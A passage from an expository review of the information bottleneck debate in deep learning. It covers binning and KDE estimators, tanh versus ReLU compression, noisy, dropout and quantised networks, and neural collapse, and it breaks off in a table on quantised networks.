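Saxe and colleagues showed the effect of binning in a very small model. The input X has a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One hidden neuron multiplies X by a weight w and applies tanh. Thirty equal bins between −1 and 1 then turn the neuron's output into a discrete T. Since X determines T,

I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the output falls in bin i. If the edges of the bin are bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, then

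pᵢ = Φ(tanh⁻¹(bᵢ₊₁)/w) − Φ(tanh⁻¹(bᵢ)/w).

The table gives the results for four weights. The last column uses ReLU instead of tanh, with bins of the same width (1/15) extending up to the largest output.

| Weight w | tanh: share of inputs in the two outermost bins | tanh: I(X;T) | ReLU: I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.64 bits | 1.14 bits |
| 1 | 9.2% | 4.88 bits | 3.33 bits |
| 10 | 86.6% | 2.04 bits | 5.11 bits |
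| 100 | 98.7% | 1.15 bits | 6.80 bits |

At w = 0.1 the tanh outputs stay close to zero, and 82% of the inputs fall in the four middle bins. At w = 1 the outputs spread almost evenly over the bins, and the information nearly reaches its maximum of log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits. With larger weights, most outputs are close to −1 or 1. At w = 100 the binned output gives little more than the sign of X, which is 1 bit of information.

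Weights usually start small and grow during training, so a tanh neuron moves down the table, and its estimated information rises and then falls. Saxe and colleagues argue that this growth is practically unavoidable. With small weights tanh is almost a straight line, and a network of such neurons can compute only linear functions, so it has to use the curved part of tanh to learn nonlinear ones. Yet the neuron loses no information at any point in the table, because even at w = 100 its exact output still determines X.

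The values in the ReLU column never fall as w grows. Half of the inputs are negative and give an output of zero, whatever the weight. The outputs for the other half have no upper limit, so they keep spreading over more bins. Each doubling of w doubles the number of bins they occupy, which adds one bit for half of the inputs, or about half a bit on average.

The fall in the tanh column depends on where the bins are. Saxe and colleagues also tried bins with edges evenly spaced in wX, the sum before tanh is applied, which makes the bins very narrow near −1 and 1. The single neuron's information then kept rising with w. When they measured the full tanh network from the 2017 task this way, most layers no longer showed compression, although the network and its training were unchanged.

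### ReLU networks and other estimators

The full networks behaved much like the single neuron. After reproducing the two phases with tanh, Saxe and colleagues changed the activation function to ReLU. Because ReLU outputs have no upper limit, they trained the network first, found the smallest and largest outputs across all of training, and divided that range into 100 equal bins. I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the output layer, whose two sigmoid neurons flatten out on both sides, compressed. Both the tanh and ReLU networks generalised well.

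Histograms of the neurons' outputs supported the explanation. In the tanh network, the outputs of the last three layers ended up mostly in the top and bottom bins. In the ReLU layers, the share of outputs at exactly zero stayed roughly constant while the rest spread out.

To check that binning alone was not responsible, they also used kernel density estimation (KDE), which adds imaginary Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every neuron. Each input then contributes a small Gaussian cloud around its output, and the estimate depends on how much the clouds overlap. For P inputs with layer outputs h₁ to h_P, the information is at most

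−(1/P) Σᵢ log₂ [(1/P) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)].

The expression in square brackets is roughly the share of inputs whose outputs are close to hᵢ relative to the scale of the noise. If all outputs are far apart, the share is 1/P and the estimate is log₂ P. If they all coincide, the estimate is zero. If they form k tight, well-separated clusters of equal size, the estimate is log₂ k. Replacing σ² with 4σ² gives a lower bound.

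KDE, with σ² = 0.1 and results averaged over 50 runs, again showed compression for tanh and none for ReLU on the 2017 task, though the tanh compression looked weaker than with bins. Two other activation functions fitted the pattern. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), which flattens out on both sides but more slowly than tanh, compressed modestly. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), which is a smooth version of ReLU, did not compress. A third estimator, which estimates entropy from the distance between each output and its nearest neighbours, also showed compression in several tanh layers and in no ReLU layer.

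On MNIST, Saxe and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 neurons and measured the information on the 10,000 test images. The tanh network compressed, and the ReLU network compressed only in its sigmoid output layer. They ran this experiment only once for each network because it required a lot of computation.

The estimators produce curves that move in the same direction but differ in height. Geiger notes that the KDE upper bound in these experiments is often lower than the binned estimate for the same layer. This is possible because the two methods blur the outputs by different amounts, so values from different estimators are not comparable on the same axis.

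### Testing the link with generalisation

Better estimators can't settle a dispute about blurring, so Saxe and colleagues also studied a case where no estimation is necessary. They trained linear networks, whose activation function simply passes each sum on unchanged, to imitate a "teacher". The teacher multiplies 100 Gaussian inputs by fixed random weights, adds the results, and adds noise with the same variance as this sum. The "student" has one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Every quantity is Gaussian, so once the analyst has chosen a noise level σ² for the hidden layer, the information follows exactly:

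I(X;T) = ½ Σₖ log₂(1 + sₖ²/σ²).

Here sₖ² is the variance of the layer's outputs along their k-th principal direction, and σ² was 1. The layer compresses only if its outputs shrink in some directions enough to outweigh any growth in others.

The student's information about the input did not fall in either of two runs. The first student generalised well. The second overfitted badly because it had as many training examples as inputs, which earlier theory had identified as the worst case for linear networks. (The paper gives 100 examples for both runs, but the figure for the first is presumably a mistake.) As it overfitted, the second student lost information about the label but not about the input.

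They then trained tanh networks on the 2017 task with only 30% of the data. These networks overfitted modestly and still compressed substantially. Together with the earlier runs, this gives an example of every combination:

| | Generalises well | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses | tanh, standard training set | tanh, 30% of the data |
| Does not compress | ReLU; linear, first run | linear, as many examples as inputs |

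Compression in the information plane is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. The first column is more damaging to the theory, since Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already seen compression accompany overfitting when they trained on 5% of the patterns. The table is still consistent with a weaker link, in which compression helps some networks on some tasks. The linear example is also a special case, because all its inputs have the same variance and, by design, no direction is more relevant than another. In real data the inputs that vary most may also matter most, a possibility that Saxe and colleagues say they did not investigate.

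Saxe and colleagues also tested the objection that when some inputs are pure noise, a network must compress to generalise, because it has to learn to ignore them. They trained another linear network with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones that did not affect the teacher's output. The hidden layer's information about the relevant inputs rose strongly. Its information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, so the network did learn to suppress them. But I(X;T) for all 100 inputs together showed no compression phase.

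The suppression also happened while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards. The intuition behind the theory, that good networks discard irrelevant detail, can therefore be correct even when the information plane doesn't show it. The plane's horizontal axis measures relevant and irrelevant information together, so a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. The experimenters could easily separate the two here only because they had decided which inputs were irrelevant.

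### Testing the role of noise

Saxe and colleagues rejected the diffusion argument's claim that random weights imply a high H(X|T). The weights are random across training runs, but H(X|T) measures uncertainty about the inputs to a single trained network.

Suppose, for example, that training always gives each of the four pictures from the start its own code, but which picture gets which code is random. There are 24 equally likely assignments, so someone who has not seen the trained network has log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of uncertainty about which one it uses. Once the network is known, however, its code identifies the picture, so H(X|T) is zero in all 24 cases and no network has compressed anything.

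Saxe and colleagues trained tanh and ReLU networks with both SGD and full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set to compute every step. In full-batch training, only the starting weights are random. The tanh networks compressed robustly with both methods, while the ReLU networks did not do so with either. Randomness in the training steps is therefore not necessary for compression.

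Saxe and colleagues found that the change from drift to diffusion is real but unrelated to compression. It occurred in every network they examined, including ReLU networks that did not compress and a linear network with a single hidden neuron, which cannot compress as long as its weight grows. They explain that small starting weights all need to grow, so at first the gradients from different training examples point in similar directions. Near a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is close to zero, but the gradients from individual examples still point in different directions. The saturation of tanh neurons is another possible reason why training slows down during the compression phase, because where tanh is flat, a change in the weights hardly changes the output and the gradients are small.

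### The exchange at ICLR

ICLR reviews papers publicly on the website OpenReview, where Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together" before the paper was accepted. They wrote that "the authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe's group responded with the KDE and nearest-neighbour experiments, which still showed no compression in ReLU networks. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*.

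The charge of poor estimation misses the main point of the critique. In the linear networks, the information can be calculated exactly once the noise level is fixed. The tanh curve changes with the placement of the bins, and a better estimator can't fix this because the quantity being estimated is infinite. But the ReLU counterexample does matter, because the claim that ReLU networks don't compress also depends on a choice of blur. Saxe and colleagues used the same bins throughout training. As the one-neuron table shows, the ReLU estimate then rises merely because the weights grow, and this rise could hide compression of another kind.

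Saxe and colleagues qualified their claim about ReLU in the 2019 version of their paper. In 2018 they wrote that ReLU "does not exhibit a compression phase". In 2019 they added "under standard training procedures", and wrote in the discussion that functions like ReLU "do not always compress". They also say in the 2019 abstract that the three claims reflect the assumptions needed to get a finite value for the information.

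Tishby still held to the diffusion mechanism in *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, a conference talk from March 2018. In his account, noisy gradients bring the weights to a Gibbs distribution, the most random distribution compatible with a given average error. In tutorial slides from that September, Tishby (2018) again named this convergence as the mechanism of compression. Neither the talk's abstract nor the slides' summary of the theory addresses the full-batch result.

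### Later estimators

Other groups soon found compression in ReLU networks. Noshad and colleagues (2019) introduced an estimator called EDGE, which bins a layer's outputs and then applies a random hash function, which assigns each binned output to one of a limited number of codes. Lorenzen and colleagues report that EDGE showed both the fitting and compression phases in the ReLU case that Saxe's group had used as a counterexample. According to Geiger, EDGE also showed compression on MNIST with both tanh and ReLU. He reports that it showed compression in a convolutional network, the type usually used for images, too, although I(T;Y) in that network was high almost from the start, with no clear fitting phase. EDGE still has the underlying problem, because outputs that lie close together get the same code, so the estimate falls when points move together, whether or not the network has lost any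 information.

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) replaced the fixed bins with bins recomputed for every layer at every epoch. They placed the bin edges at percentiles of the layer's outputs, so that the bins are narrow where outputs are dense. For KDE, they scaled the noise to each layer's largest output. In the one-neuron model, percentile bins would make I(X;T) the same at every weight for both tanh and ReLU, so growth of the weights alone could neither create nor hide compression.

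With this correction, the results on the 2017 task varied from run to run. In Geiger's summary, the estimate of I(X;T) could rise and then fall, fall and then rise, only rise, or stay constant, depending on the starting weights. Some ReLU networks showed compression when measured with adaptive bins, but the average over runs did not. With adaptive KDE, compression appeared late in the training of a ReLU network. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also produced compression in ReLU networks, perhaps because it leaves many neurons inactive.

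These experiments weaken the strict division between tanh and ReLU, but they hardly restore the original theory. The compression phase can come early, late or never, depending on the starting weights, so it is not a general feature of training. Chelombiev and colleagues did find that compression in the final layer was correlated with better generalisation. Geiger considers this plausible because the final layer holds the probabilities that the network assigns to the labels. As the network becomes more confident, these probabilities move towards 0 and 1 and fill fewer bins. The correlation therefore concerns the network's confidence and does not support the idea that hidden layers must discard information about the input.

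Gabrié and colleagues (2018) calculated the information with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for systems with many random parts. The method requires wide layers and weight matrices with a particular kind of randomness, so they designed their networks to keep that property during training. They used synthetic data and assumed a little noise, with a variance of 10⁻⁵, for the calculation. In networks that combined linear layers with either ReLU or hardtanh, a version of tanh made of straight lines, I(X;T) fell during training, sometimes after a short rise. With hardtanh alone, the change in I(X;T) depended on the size of the starting weights.

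This is direct evidence that ReLU networks can compress. But the compression did not track generalisation, and Gabrié and colleagues called the relationship between the two elusive. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, also concluded that compression happens even in ReLU networks and is uncorrelated with the ability to generalise.

*Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (Herwana and Kadian, 2022) reported both phases of the 2017 theory, fitting and then compression, in a ReLU network trained on digits that another network had generated from MNIST. The network adds noise to its hidden representation, so the information is finite and Herwana and Kadian could bound it from above. But they trained it to maximise I(T;Y) − β I(X;T), which rewards compression directly, and the strength of that reward strongly affected how far the network fitted before it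 began to compress. The experiment shows that a network can fit and then compress when its objective rewards both, but it does not show that ordinary training, which rewards only correct labels, leads to compression.

### Which claims survive

The claim that SGD noise causes compression has held up worst. The argument for it confuses two kinds of uncertainty, and tanh networks compress even when their training steps contain no noise. The training method may still affect how much networks compress. Geiger cites an experiment in which plain SGD compressed the final layer more than Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight. But both methods use random mini-batches, so the difference need not come from noise.

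The claim that compression causes generalisation does not hold in general either. Besides the counterexamples from Saxe's group, Geiger points to wide and convolutional layers whose binned outputs differ for nearly every image in the dataset throughout training. I(X;T) therefore stays close to its maximum, yet the networks perform very well. Geiger finds the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one.

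The two phases have been observed only in some networks and under some measurements. Lorenzen and colleagues sorted the 20 lines of work in Geiger's survey of the information plane into six that found compression, five that did not and nine with mixed results. One of the five is a 2020 study by Shwartz-Ziv himself and Alemi on ensembles of infinitely wide networks. This count can't settle the matter, because the groups used different estimators, and Geiger argues that two results conflict only if the same estimator produced them.

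Saxe and colleagues were right that saturation produces the compression in the original tanh experiment, and their distinction between tanh and ReLU holds for fixed bins and fixed noise. Later exact counts in networks with coarsely rounded activations also showed some compression in hidden tanh layers and none in hidden ReLU layers. But saturation can't be the only cause, because ReLU networks sometimes compress when the bins adapt to the size of their outputs. Geiger attributes compression in both cases to the layer's outputs for different inputs moving closer together relative to the bin width or the noise, either because they all shrink or because they cluster.

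## Noisy networks, and whether compression is really clustering

One way to avoid the dispute over blurring is to make the blur part of the network. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, first circulated in 2018, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) added random noise to every hidden neuron and passed the noisy value to the next layer. In such a network I(X;T) is finite and depends on the weights, so a fall in it is a real loss of information. They found that I(X;T) can fall during training, and that it falls when the points of a representation form tight clusters, mostly of inputs with the same label. They concluded that the earlier experiments on noise-free networks had been measuring this clustering too. Later experiments with other kinds of noise found that a network can also lose information without clustering, or cluster without losing information.

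### Noise inside the network

Each hidden layer of a noisy network computes

Tₖ = fₖ(Tₖ₋₁) + Zₖ,

where fₖ is the layer's usual function of the layer before it. Zₖ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, drawn afresh for every neuron and every input. The output layer has no noise. Unlike the noise that Saxe and colleagues added only for the measurement, this noise carries through to the later layers, so the data processing inequality holds again.

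The noise limits how much information a neuron can transmit, which would otherwise be unlimited. A tanh output lies between −1 and 1, so its variance is at most 1, and by the standard formula for a Gaussian channel it can transmit at most ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits. At σ = 0.005, the noise level in the main experiment, the limit is 7.6 bits per neuron.

Results about noisy networks apply to ordinary networks only if the two kinds behave similarly. To check this, Goldfeld and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST without noise and at several noise levels, with eight random starts each, and counted errors on the validation images. On average, the noise-free networks made 50 errors, while the noisy ones made 50 at σ = 0.05, 51 at 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. At the low noise levels, the hidden layers' outputs also resembled those of noise-free networks trained from the same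 starting weights.

They switched the noise off for testing, according to an appendix. The error counts therefore show only that training with a little noise leads to similarly good weights, not that a network classifies as well while the noise is on.

### Estimating the information

For a noisy layer, the mutual information is a difference of two entropies,

I(X;T) = h(T) − average over x of h(T|X = x).

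Here h is differential entropy, −∫ p log p, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. It can be negative, but the difference is still the mutual information. Goldfeld and colleagues estimate it as follows.

1. Run n inputs through the network and record the layer's outputs just before the layer adds its own noise.
2. Place a Gaussian cloud of width σ on each recorded output. The average of these clouds stands in for the distribution of T, and its entropy is the estimate of h(T).
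3. Run a single input x through the network many times, with new noise in the earlier layers each time. Place clouds on these outputs in the same way to estimate h(T|X = x).
4. Repeat step 3 for every input, average the results, and subtract the average from h(T).

The entropy of such a mixture of clouds has no closed-form expression, so they estimate it by drawing random points from the mixture and averaging −log of its density at those points. Step 3 is unnecessary for the first hidden layer, because no noise comes before that layer and h(T|X = x) is the entropy of the layer's own noise.

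The method works better than a general-purpose estimator because the shape of the noise is known. The data only have to show where the clouds sit. For a layer of d neurons with outputs between −1 and 1, the expected error is at most

[8cᵈ + d log(1 + 1/σ²)] / (4√n),

where c is a constant that does not depend on n or d. Four times as many samples halve this bound. For comparison, Goldfeld and colleagues cite a kernel estimator whose error shrinks roughly as n^(−s/(s+d)), where s measures the smoothness of the distribution and is at most 2. With ten neurons, halving that error takes at least 64 times as many samples.

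The term cᵈ is still a severe limit because it grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Estimating Differential Entropy under Gaussian Convolutions* (2018) proves that no estimator can avoid exponential growth. The proof uses sets of points far enough apart to distinguish through the noise. The number of points that fit grows exponentially with the dimension, and estimating the entropy of a distribution over so many points takes a correspondingly large sample. The upper bound in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) is also exponential in d, and it is proportional to 1/√n. For noise of about 0.1, Goldfeld's group calculate that removing the bias in the worst case takes at least 2^(0.99d) samples, or about a thousand for 10 neurons and about 10³⁸ for 128.

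Even for the small network from 2017, the bound required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error below about 1.2 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the result. They warn in their appendix that estimates can agree with one another and still all be biased. The guarantee therefore applies to the method when it has enough samples, but the published curves also depend on this stability check.

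### One neuron and four inputs

Goldfeld and colleagues compare a noisy layer to a radio channel. Each input is a signal, the noise blurs it, and I(X;T) is roughly the logarithm of the number of signals a receiver could still tell apart. Their smallest example has one tanh neuron, noise of σ = 0.01 and four equally likely inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 have one label, and 3 has the other. Training brings the bias to about −2.3 times the weight w, so the neuron computes tanh(w(x − 2.3)). This formula gives the following values at four weights.

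| Weight w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Groups that can be told apart | I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | −0.990, −0.929, −0.572, 0.336 | 4 | 2.0 bits |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 3 | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.999, 0.970 | 2 | 0.8 bits |

As w grows, the four outputs first spread out, and then the three with the same label approach −1, the lower limit of tanh, one after another. In the training run, the information dipped at around epochs 1,000 and 10,000, when the second and third of these outputs merged with the first. In the last row, the information is 0.81 bits, which is the entropy of a label split three to one, and the neuron has lost everything about the input except its class. A noise-free neuron would have 2 bits in every row except the first.

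Whether compression appears in this example also depends on σ. If the noise is large enough, the three outputs can never be told apart, and the information only rises as the two classes separate. There is then no compression phase, even though the outputs move exactly as before.

A second example uses two neurons in sequence with leaky ReLU, which does not flatten out on either side. With eight inputs in two classes, the outputs of one class first spread, which raised the information, and then merged, which lowered it. Goldfeld's group chose the starting weights to make the effect visible, so the example shows only that compression without saturation is possible.

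### The 2017 network with noise

They then trained the network from the 2017 experiment on the same task, with tanh neurons and σ = 0.005. It reached 97% accuracy on test data. I(X;T) rose and then fell in several layers, so compression can occur when this mutual information is well defined.

The fifth layer has only three neurons, so its outputs can be plotted as points in a cube. Up to about epoch 28, the estimate grew as the points moved apart along a curve. Around epoch 80, the points began to cluster and the estimate dropped. Later, the saturating neurons pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube, and the estimate dropped further. Distances between pairs of points showed the same pattern. From the third layer on, the points formed tight clusters, mostly with others that shared their label.

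To test whether saturation drove the compression, Goldfeld and colleagues trained the network again with a constraint on its weights. After each ordinary training step they applied a second one,

W ← W − α(WWᵀ − I)W,

with a small α. Here I is the identity matrix. The extra step pulls the weight matrix towards orthonormality, meaning that each neuron's incoming weights have a length of 1 and lie at right angles to those of the other neurons in the layer. The weights then cannot grow large enough to saturate most neurons. Apart from small fluctuations at the start, compression vanished, and so did the tight clusters.

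The constrained network generalised slightly better, with 98% accuracy. Its test loss never rose, whereas the unconstrained network's began rising at about epoch 3,200, while its fourth and fifth layers were compressing. This is further evidence against the claim that compression causes generalisation, but it is modest because the accuracies differ by one percentage point and constraining the weights can help for other reasons.

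Other versions of the network are evidence against a simple link between saturation and compression. A purely linear network, which reached 89% accuracy with σ = 0.01, also lost information, because its points formed several clusters and its narrow layers projected them into fewer dimensions. A ReLU network showed almost no compression, because the spread of its positive outputs roughly cancelled the clustering at zero.

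The most awkward result for the method came from the tanh network when σ was raised from 0.005 to 0.01. Its neurons saturated and its points clustered as before, but compression was very mild because the wider noise had blurred points of the same class together before the clusters tightened. Building the noise into the network makes I(X;T) a true property of that network, but the researcher still chooses σ, and whether a compression phase appears can depend on that choice. Goldfeld and colleagues recommend the σ that gives the best performance on held-out data, but acknowledge sometimes using a higher one because estimation at low noise takes too much computation.

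### What bins and kernels measure

In a noise-free network, the binned estimate of I(X;T) equals the entropy of the binned outputs. Goldfeld and colleagues also plotted this entropy for their noisy networks, using bins ten times as wide as σ. Its values differed from I(X;T), but the two curves rose and fell together. The curves in the 2017 paper and in the critique by Saxe's group therefore show how tightly the points cluster at the scale of the bins.

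Geiger develops this geometric reading in his 2022 review. He illustrates it with 512 data points in four classes, measured at three bin sizes. In a simplified version, suppose each class has its own cluster of 128 points and no two points coincide. The exact I(X;T) is then log₂ 512 = 9 bits.

| Bin size | Contents of each occupied bin | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | two whole classes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
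| Medium | one whole class | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Fine | one point | 9 bits | 2 bits |

The points are the same in all three rows. With coarse bins the layer seems to have lost half the label information, with medium bins it looks like a perfect bottleneck, and with fine bins it seems not to have compressed at all.

During training the bins usually stay fixed and the points move. Suppose every point starts in its own bin. If each class contracts into its own bin, the estimate falls from 9 bits to 2. If the whole cloud of points shrinks into a single bin without clustering by class, the estimate falls to zero. Both changes are geometric compression, and neither loses information, because the points stay distinct. Kernel estimates behave the same way, with the width of the imaginary noise in place of the bin width.

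This explains why information planes from different estimators can't be compared. Fixed bins respond to both shrinking and clustering of the outputs, while bins that adapt to the outputs' range shrink with them and so respond only to clustering. The same network can therefore show compression in one plot but not the other, even though both calculations are correct. On this reading, the conflicting results in Geiger's survey are much less puzzling, because the studies blurred their representations in different ways and at different scales.

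Geiger also warns that a fitting phase may be invisible. In the fine-bin row, each bin identifies a single point and hence its label, so I(T;Y) is at its maximum even before training, when the network's predictions are worthless.

Estimates can violate the data processing inequality for a similar reason. For example, a neuron might output 0.015, 0.035, 0.055 and 0.075 for four equally likely inputs. With bins 0.1 wide, all four values fall in one bin, so the estimate is 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies them by ten, they fall in four different bins and the estimate rises to 2 bits, although the layer has only moved the points further apart and added no information about the input.

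Binning also detects clusters poorly in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues examined a noise-free convolutional network on MNIST with only two bins per neuron, one for negative outputs and one for positive. Each layer's binned entropy stayed at about 13.3 bits throughout training, which means nearly all 10,000 images still had their own combination of bins. Yet the network was clustering the images, since distances within a class separated from distances between classes in its last two layers after a single epoch. The binned entropy of most individual neurons in the third layer also declined gradually over the 128 epochs.

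### Neural collapse

A more direct way to measure clustering comes from research on neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described a regular pattern in the last hidden layer of classifiers that continue training after they have stopped making errors on the training data. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists its four properties:

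- The outputs for each class shrink towards their class mean.
- The class means become equally long and point in directions as far apart as possible, measured from the overall average.
- The weights for each class in the final classifier line up with that class's mean.
- The network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

Researchers often use the first property alone as a measure of geometric compression. For c classes with means μᵢ and within-class variances Varᵢ, one version is

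NC = 1/(c(c − 1)) · Σ (Varᵢ + Varⱼ) / ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes. A small value means tight, well-separated clusters. Multiplying every output by the same factor changes the numerator and the denominator equally, so NC ignores uniform shrinking and responds only to clustering. Some later theory treats neural collapse as a cause of compression, but whether the two occur together at all is a question for experiment.

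### Dropout as a source of noise

Few networks in practical use add Gaussian noise to their neurons, but many use dropout, which multiplies each neuron's output by a random number during training. In *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) asked whether dropout noise also makes I(X;T) finite.

Binary dropout, the most common kind, does not make the mutual information between a continuous input and a layer's output finite. It switches each neuron off at random with a fixed probability, so there is always some chance that all neurons stay on. In that case, the layer's exact output gives infinite information about the input. Not knowing which neurons were on reduces this information by at most one bit per neuron, which is a finite amount, so the total is still infinite.

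Continuous dropout multiplies each output by a number from a continuous distribution, for example a Gaussian with mean 1, so the amount of noise is proportional to the output. A neuron whose output is close to zero therefore receives almost no noise and could transmit a great deal of information. Adilova and her co-authors proved that I(X;T) is nevertheless finite in ReLU networks if the inputs and their probability density are bounded.

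When noise is proportional to the outputs, halving all the outputs also halves the noise, so the information stays the same. Uniform shrinking therefore cannot lower the true information, although it does lower an estimate made with fixed bins.

Adilova and colleagues estimated the information in three networks with Gaussian dropout, a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST and a ResNet18 on the colour images of CIFAR-10. Their estimator showed clear compression in all three, while binning showed none at any bin size they tried. They suggest that either the compression in these networks is not geometric or binning had too few samples to detect it. A binned estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of samples, and the true information may lie far above that.

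They also trained networks with a penalty on I(X;T), using a form of dropout whose noise level the network learns. A large network compressed with a weak penalty but hardly did with a strong one, perhaps because too little information got through in the first place. In a network with a quarter as many filters and the weak penalty, I(X;T) rose throughout training until it reached about the level that the large network had compressed to. I(X;T) can therefore reach the same final value by rising or by falling.

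### Five hundred trained models

The 2023 study did not establish whether the loss of information came from clustering. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) tested the connection in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, using about 500 trained models across eight combinations of architecture and dataset. Four of the five datasets contain images, and the other contains news texts.

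They first extended the proof of finite information from ReLU to analytic activation functions, which include tanh, the sigmoid and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. The difficulty is again outputs near zero, where the noise nearly vanishes. The proof uses the fact that an analytic function can't stay close to zero over a large region unless it is zero everywhere. Near points where the output is zero, its size is at least C·r^q, where r is the distance to the nearest such point and C and q are constants. The logarithm of the output therefore goes to minus infinity slowly enough that its average is finite, just as the area under log r between 0 and 1 is finite.

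Half of the combinations used the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), a training method that adds Gaussian noise and lets the network learn how much. It minimises

I(X;T|Y) + β · cross-entropy,

where I(X;T|Y) is the information about the input beyond what the label already gives. A large β favours accuracy over compression. The other half used Gaussian dropout with a fixed noise level, and an extra term in the loss that either encouraged or discouraged clustering. The researchers measured each model once, at the end of training, and compared ranks instead of raw values because they did not expect a linear relationship.

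In the CEB and dropout models, tighter clusters went with more information about the input, the opposite of what we would expect if clustering and loss of information were the same thing. The rank correlation between information and NC, which is low when clusters are tight, was −0.75 on the training data and −0.83 on the test data for the CEB models, and −0.46 on the training data for the dropout models. The relation was not simply linear, however. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, strong clustering occurred with both high and low information, and weak clustering also occurred with low information.

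A toy model explains how this can happen. Each class has a centre in a plane. The network places an input's noise-free point near the centre of its class, with variance s² in each direction, and then adds noise with variance σ². The information beyond the label is

I(X;T|Y) = log₂(1 + s²/σ²),

while the clusters, as NC measures them, have a total variance of s² + σ² in each direction. A few values, chosen here for easy arithmetic, show how the two quantities separate.

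| Change | s² | σ² | Information beyond the label | Variance within a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2 bits | 0.04 |
| Points draw together | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.02 |
| Noise increases | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 bit | 0.06 |
| Both shrink tenfold | 0.003 | 0.001 | 2 bits | 0.004 |

Drawing the points together removes one bit of information and tightens the clusters. Increasing the noise also removes one bit, but it loosens the clusters. In the last row, the clusters are ten times tighter than at the start, and no information is lost.

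The model also reconciles the 2026 result with that of Goldfeld and colleagues, who fixed the noise and followed the points during training. Their setup corresponds to the second row, so clustering and loss of information went together. CEB training can also change the noise. With a low β, it adds a lot of noise, which lowers the information, blurs the clusters and makes the classifier worse. With a higher β, accuracy, information and clustering all increase. A noisy network can therefore lose information through either clustering or added noise.

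The correlation between information and NC changed sign across three sets of dropout models that Adilova and colleagues compared, with values of −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37. They describe the sets as underfitting, normal and overfitting, and suggest, but did not test, that how well a model generalises may influence both quantities. Part of the difference could come from the network or the data rather than the training settings, because one set consists of models trained on CIFAR-100, while the other two are VGG11 networks trained on photographs of house numbers.

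The estimates are also open to doubt because the representations had between 64 and 512 dimensions, far more than Goldfeld's method can practically handle. For CEB, the group used an upper bound that the training objective already provides for the information. For dropout, they trained separate networks to estimate the two entropies, which they argue usually underestimates the information. It is reassuring that the two approaches err in opposite directions and still both give a negative correlation. But when the group tried two other estimators on one of the dropout setups, one gave similar results apart from two outliers, and the other barely converged.

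## Quantised and binary networks, where the information is finite

Noise inside a network makes I(X;T) finite but hard to estimate. Rounding also makes it finite, and it can then be measured by counting. A quantised network rounds each neuron's output to one of a fixed number of levels before passing it on, and a binary network has only two levels. Engineers developed such networks to save memory and computing time, for example on phones.

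If each of d neurons has 2ᵏ levels, the layer has 2^(kd) possible states. When the network adds no randomness, the input determines the state, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T), as in the 2017 count. This entropy depends only on how often each state occurs and is at most kd bits. A quantised network passes the rounded values to the next layer, whereas the 2017 experiment rounded the outputs only to measure them. If two inputs produce the same state in a quantised layer, they also produce the same state in every later layer, so a fall in H(T) is a real loss of information and the data processing inequality holds. The result still depends on the number of levels, which the researcher chooses, just as Goldfeld's group chose the amount of noise.

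### Networks with 4-, 8- and 32-bit activations

Lorenzen and colleagues used quantised networks to revisit the dispute over tanh and ReLU. During training, their networks rounded each layer's outputs to 2ᵏ evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest output of that layer in the current epoch. Only the gradient calculation ignored the rounding. Because the levels follow the range of the outputs, multiplying all outputs by the same factor leaves the information unchanged. With fixed bins, the information estimate for a ReLU layer rises merely because the weights grow.

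The main experiment used the 2017 task and network with 8-bit activations, which have 256 levels. Lorenzen and colleagues trained 50 networks with tanh and 50 with ReLU for 8,000 epochs each, and counted states over all 4,096 patterns. The output layer used softmax, which turns its sums into label probabilities.

| Layer | tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Output | fits, then compresses | fits, then compresses |
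| Last hidden | fits, with a brief early compression, then compresses | fits; I(X;T) rises slightly after about epoch 1,800 |
| Earlier hidden | almost constant, at high values | fit, with little or no compression |

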